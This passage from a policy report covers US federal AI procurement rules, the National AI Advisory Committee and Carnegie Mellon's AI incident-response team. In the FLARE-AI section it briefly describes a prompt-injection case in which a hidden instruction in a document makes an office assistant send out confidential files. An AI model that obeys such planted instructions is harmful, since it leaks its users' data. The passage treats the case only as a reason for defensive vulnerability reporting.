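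The White House budget office got further because it could instruct agencies directly. In September 2024 it told them, in memorandum M-24-18, to involve privacy and technical staff in AI purchases, obtain enough information to judge systems that affect rights or safety, and avoid dependence on a single vendor. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-22, which emphasizes competition and American-made AI. The new memorandum still calls for agencies to secure clear pricing and the ability to move their data to another vendor, both of which address traps on Ghani's list.

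A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers the use of AI and comes closer to his five steps. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them. Where appropriate, they must also offer appeals and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies can waive these requirements in some cases. Ghani wanted communities to help set a system's goals, which goes further than asking them for feedback.

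#### The General Services Administration's clause

The newest rules are contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for AI capabilities. After industry objected, GSA issued a narrower version in June that applied only when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes government data. That draft excluded models built into common products such as word processors, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools again, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The terms took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking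 is to follow.

Under the final clause, the government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less reliable. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Roberts thought agencies neglected control after awarding a contract, and these terms give them some of it.

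The clause covers much less of what Ghani wanted vendors to show before an agency chooses a system. The comparison below uses the terms that Will and Wiley describe.

| Ghani's nine items | GSA's 2026 clause |
|---|---|
| How the vendor built the system and what it optimizes | Some documentation on request, but no listed duty to state what the model optimizes |
| What tests the vendor ran | Testing methods on request, for one set of principles; the government may run its own tests |
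| Whom the system works for and whom it fails | The government may test for bias; no listed duty to report results by group |
| How long trials lasted and how results changed | Notice if performance gets materially worse; no trial listed |
| Risks and plans to reduce them | Notice if safety protections become weaker; no plan listed |
| Any extra data needed to measure equity | None listed |
| How to compare the system with human decisions | None listed |
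| Explanations and recourse for people affected | None listed |
| A plan for continuous improvement | None listed |

The clause has a different purpose, mainly protecting government data, so not every gap is a failure. M-25-21 fills some of the gaps for high-impact systems, including those on appeals and monitoring. The clause's scope is a more important limit. Ghani's own projects mostly used models that score cases from an agency's records, for example to identify children at risk of lead poisoning. Such models can affect people's lives, but GSA's clause would not apply to one that contains no language model. Ghani wanted the requirements to depend on how a system is used, while GSA's depend on the type of technology and the data it handles.

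The principles in the table's second row come from a July 2025 executive order, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the list of principles from its final clause but still asks vendors for documentation and testing methods related to them. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the shorter version would do much less harm, but that officials could still use it to push a political agenda on vendors. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave its purchasing officials guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in October 2026.

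This bears on Paul's objection in a way that participants in the 2023 hearing did not anticipate. Purchasing rules do little to stop officials from influencing speech and can give them a new way to do it. Ghani was right that a buyer should state its values openly, but if those values concern what an AI system may say, stating them openly does not settle whether the government should be choosing them.

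A vendor may also have its own values, and Ghani's process does not cover conflicts between those and the buyer's. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its model available for "all lawful purposes", and the dispute ended with an order to all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

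#### Purchases that avoid the rules

The tools Ghani called for to help purchasing staff may themselves use AI. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies can use AI to evaluate bids. An agency could therefore choose a seller using AI it has not examined, even if it carefully examines the AI it buys.

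Local governments have a more basic difficulty. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Nari Johnson, Hoda Heidari and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh interviewed staff in seven US cities. They found that cities often acquire AI without going through the conventional purchasing process. A department might accept a free tool or buy one cheap enough to avoid competitive bidding. Better templates for requests for proposals can't help in these cases, because the city never issues a request. Ghani's questions would still be useful, but a city would have to ask them whenever it starts using an AI tool, whatever the price.

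## Krishnan on the National AI Advisory Committee, and Carnegie Mellon's policy role since the hearings

Krishnan and Espinel were both members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) when they testified, as Hickenlooper noted in his opening statement, but neither spoke for it. The committee held a public meeting that same day, and in October 2023 it issued advice on an emergency team for AI and on government purchasing, two subjects senators had recently discussed.

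### A committee that can only advise

Congress called for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defense bill that became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The Commerce Department named the first 27 members in April 2022, including Krishnan, who had been dean of Heinz College since 2009. Members serve three-year terms and can serve two in a row, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dean Appointed to National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*.

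The committee can advise the president on almost anything to do with AI, including research, jobs, legal rights and cooperation with allies, but no one has to follow its advice. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), members are unpaid, and NIST expects to spend about $750,000 a year on the committee, plus the time of two full-time staff. A NIST employee must call or approve every meeting and approve its agenda.

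Krishnan told the Senate that he led the committee's AI Futures working group, which was developing the idea of a "trust infrastructure" for AI. The charter bars working groups from sending advice directly to the president. The full committee has to agree to it first, so it is hard to tell from the published documents what any one member contributed.

### What the committee recommended

NAIAC published its first annual report in May 2023, with 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions, according to NAIAC (2024). One proposed action was for at least three agencies to try NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and report what they had learned within a year. Four months after the report, Krishnan, who said he was speaking only for himself, went further and asked the Senate to make the framework compulsory for every agency without waiting for a trial.

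NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) matches the first-year proposals with parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The committee had proposed a chief AI officer in each agency, for example, and the order required one. This shows that the White House and the committee agreed, but it is weak evidence that the committee influenced the order. The report also lists the AI Safety Institute at NIST among the recommendations that the White House had carried out. NAIAC made that recommendation in December 2023, a month after NIST had announced a consortium to support the institute.

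The committee also noted that the Future of AI Innovation Act cited its work. Cantwell, Young, Blackburn and Hickenlooper, who had all attended Krishnan's hearing, introduced that bill in April 2024. It did not become law.

#### Training data and safety

The advisory committee did less on the documentation of training data, Krishnan's main subject at the Senate. In February 2024 it heard from four speakers on data transparency, including Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it published the proceedings that May. NIST's *NAIAC*, a list of the committee's work up to January 2025, classes the proceedings as "non-decisional", meaning that they record a discussion and not agreed advice. The list includes no formal recommendation devoted to training data.

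The committee did reach formal findings on AI safety, after two panels in March 2024 whose speakers included Vincent Conitzer and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon. The first finding in NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) is that safety depends on how people and institutions use a system as well as on how the technology performs. Ghani had told the House much the same in 2020, and the Block Center made a similar argument in its memo. The view was common among specialists by 2024, so the finding does not show that Ghani or the Block Center influenced the committee.

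#### The emergency team

The recommendation closest to Krishnan's testimony is NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023). It proposes an AI Lead Rapid Response Team, which the Commerce Department would sponsor with other agencies such as Defense or Energy. The team would keep a current list of alerts and risks, help developers test their systems, work with industry on standards, and help train federal employees. It would deal with issues ranging from deepfake videos and leaks of personal data to AI's effect on the stability of financial markets.

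Krishnan or his group very probably supplied much of the document, though it doesn't name a working group and the committee as a whole adopted it. Its list of the team's duties, which starts with cataloging incidents and recording vulnerabilities, is nearly the same as the one Krishnan had given the Senate a month before, and it uses the same precedent, CERT.

In November NAIAC also proposed a trial system for developers, organizations and ordinary users to report harm from AI already in use. The two proposals complement each other, since a response team can only investigate problems that someone has reported.

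#### Purchasing

NAIAC's *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023), also from October, cites Peters's opening statement and the testimony of Roberts and Li from the hearing at which Ghani testified. The committee put federal spending on AI contracts at an estimated $3.3 billion in 2022, about two and a half times the 2017 figure. It wanted senior leaders at every agency to take charge of AI purchasing and to include it in their plans for a change of president.

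Much of the document lists techniques an agency could choose from. The agency could state its objectives and let each vendor propose how to meet them, split a large purchase into smaller contracts, or write a contract under which buyer and vendor agree on the measures of success once work has begun. These techniques help an agency compare bids before it has fully worked out its goals, a problem Ghani had left open.

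Like Ghani, the committee warned that a product that works in one setting may fail in another, and it recommended testing in the setting where the agency will use it. But Ghani wanted common requirements for every agency, while the committee said agencies need not adopt every practice it listed. Those practices involve officials, vendors and technical specialists, but not the communities that Ghani wanted to involve from the start. An agency could use them all to buy a system efficiently and still choose goals that the people affected would reject.

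### Advice to the Trump administration

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Eight days later, NAIAC met to vote on a report for the new president, and FedScoop (2025) reported that the members had approved the draft.

The draft, NAIAC (2025), covers ten subjects, from jobs and schools to law enforcement, and its footnotes link the committee's priorities to orders and plans from Trump's first term in an effort to appeal to him. The draft wrongly credits him with signing the 2020 act into law in December 2019. Congress passed it over his veto more than a year later.

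Several proposals continue the arguments made in 2023. The committee suggested a shared way to test AI models for federal use, based on FedRAMP, a program that lets agencies rely on a common security review of cloud services. Officials could test models on important public services, such as applying for veterans' benefits. Shared testing would help with the questions Ghani thought every agency could ask in the same way, but it would help less with deciding which values each agency should choose.

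NAIAC also asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, whose budget was about $10 million, and for a worldwide network of AI response teams similar to the existing network of CERTs. The committee had proposed a national team more than a year earlier, and the network was a new version of that idea.

In March, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) reported that the committee had voted on a final version of its recommendations. This version was to go to NIST and the commerce secretary, and from them to the White House.

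#### Whether the committee still functions

NAIAC still exists in law. In *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed NAIAC among ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI. The committee's charter runs until September 2028 unless the government ends it sooner. NIST was looking for new members in late summer 2025 and told candidates that the committee might advise on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan.

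The committee shows much less sign of activity. Its charter calls for at least two meetings a year, but NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July 2026, listed none scheduled. The page does not name the current members, and anyone who wants a list has to email NIST. Krishnan's first term would have ended in the spring of 2025, and the page does not show whether he received a second.

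Other panels have fared worse. The administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by July 2026, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). NAIAC has some protection because Congress created it by statute, but an administration can still ignore its advice. Most likely, the committee is dormant and an official could revive it by appointing members and calling a meeting.

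### The incident team at the Software Engineering Institute

In November 2023, two months after Krishnan testified, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute founded a CERT for AI without waiting for Congress to set one up. It is called the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). According to the university's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team's job is to analyze and respond to attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, especially in defense and other critical infrastructure. The team also does research and draws on experts from across the university.

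AISIRT covers less than Krishnan or NAIAC had proposed. It deals mainly with security problems, such as tricks that make a chatbot reveal private data. A hiring model that wrongly rejects one group of applicants would not fit well within that focus, although Krishnan had named hiring to senators as a high-risk use. AISIRT also belongs to one university's research center, whereas NAIAC wanted several federal agencies to share the sponsorship and direction.

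By 2026 the team had a new source of reports. Institute staff helped outside researchers build FLARE-AI, a free website on which anyone can report a problem with an AI system. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how it works. Suppose a customer discovers that a hidden instruction in a document makes an office assistant send out confidential files:

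1. The customer fills in a form, and the site turns it into a standard report that other computer systems can read.
2. The customer chooses who should receive it, such as the model's developer, a government agency or the institute.
3. If the institute receives it, specialists from AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center review the report and look for other products with the same weakness.
4. Where necessary, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies and give the flaw a public identification number, so that users can check whether it affects them.

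The third step is the most valuable, because many products may rely on the same underlying model. A customer who reports a flaw to one vendor has no easy way to find the other affected vendors. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, said that people who report flaws often go to a single vendor and that many flaws have probably gone unreported.

In its announcement, the university presents FLARE-AI as the first formal route for reporting and coordinating such flaws. This seems inconsistent with its 2023 announcement, which invited researchers to report AI vulnerabilities to AISIRT through CERT's existing form. That earlier route may have been too little known or too limited to serve the whole field. The need for a new one in 2026 suggests that founding AISIRT had not solved the reporting problem. AISIRT also has no power to make a company repair its product.

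The federal government has taken up parts of the idea. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center led by the Department of Homeland Security where critical infrastructure operators could share information about threats to AI. More recent federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI security flaws, and the university expects CERT and FLARE-AI to be able to feed reports into it. These plans, like AISIRT, concentrate on security and leave out much of the wider monitoring that NAIAC wanted.

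### Krishnan's conflict of interest

Krishnan had urged Congress to build the AI response body through federally funded centers, and Carnegie Mellon runs one of them, the Software Engineering Institute. New work for the institute would bring the university money and influence, so Krishnan had an institutional conflict of interest even if he had nothing to gain personally.

Researchers at the institute had already concluded in the summer of 2023 that an AI response team was urgently needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Krishnan was therefore asking Congress for a body much like one that colleagues at Carnegie Mellon wanted to create. He led a different part of the university, and the public record does not establish how much he knew about their plans.

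In its October document, NAIAC also favored a federally funded center. It cited CERT's start at the institute as a precedent, listed cybersecurity and AI engineering among the useful skills, and thought a location near leading universities might be particularly valuable. The institute fits that description well. When it launched AISIRT, its director, Paul Nielsen, spoke of the need "to support advancing the safe and responsible development and adoption of AI". The committee had used almost the same words to describe the purpose of its own team. The document does not disclose that a member's university ran one of the candidates.

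There is still a good case for the choice. Companies may be reluctant to show a regulator or a competitor the details of a weakness in their products. A federally funded center is neither, and it can receive proprietary information and handle classified work as well as public reports. It can also start quickly. DARPA announced the first CERT less than six weeks after the Morris worm began to spread, and AISIRT opened within months of the institute deciding it needed one. The institute had 35 years of experience coordinating repairs among companies that do not normally cooperate. A new agency would have had to hire the same scarce specialists and win the trust of the same companies.

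The committee noted that several existing centers could do the work, and mentioned the strengths of the Energy Department's national laboratories. It did not reserve the work for Carnegie Mellon. Krishnan's post was also public, since his title was on the witness list.

The way NAIAC's members were chosen also created conflicts of this kind. Of the 23 members listed in May 2024, 11 worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. The law calls for members from industry and universities because they know the subject, but the people who know it best often work for organizations with something to gain. The 2024 charter requires members appointed for their individual expertise to disclose their finances and follow federal ethics rules. Members with a conflict on a matter do not count toward the quorum for it.

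On balance, Krishnan's advice was sound but incomplete. He could have compared the institute with other possible hosts, or recommended an open competition to run the new center. Either would have taken little time and helped senators separate the argument for a federally funded center from the argument for his own university's center.

### Work with NIST and the 2025 summit

Carnegie Mellon's ties to NIST grew closer after the hearings. The university joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organizations that help NIST develop ways to measure and test AI. In September 2024 NIST awarded the university $6 million for a joint research center on the same subject. Krishnan's plan for independent validation reports depends on such research, because an auditor can't certify that a hiring system is reliable until there is an accepted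 way to measure its reliability.

The government's priorities changed while this work was under way. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name and revised its research scope (NIST, 2026). The consortium still works on measurement, but NIST now describes the aim as promoting the development and use of AI. Existing members kept their places, although NIST said it might ask them to sign amended agreements.

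Better measurement is useful under either description, because a test that shows how often a model gives wrong answers helps both a cautious regulator and a company that wants to sell the model. But someone has to run the tests and publish the results. By November 2026 the federal center that assesses new AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence. Krishnan had wanted auditors whom the public could trust because they were independent of the developers. A testing center also needs some independence from politicians if the public is to trust its results as much.

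On 15 July 2025 the university hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit, its most prominent political event of the period. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, organized the summit, and Trump attended. It had little to do with auditing. Companies announced about $90 billion in planned investment in the state, much of it for data centers and the power to run them. About two years earlier, officials had come to the same campus to discuss how to manage AI's risks.
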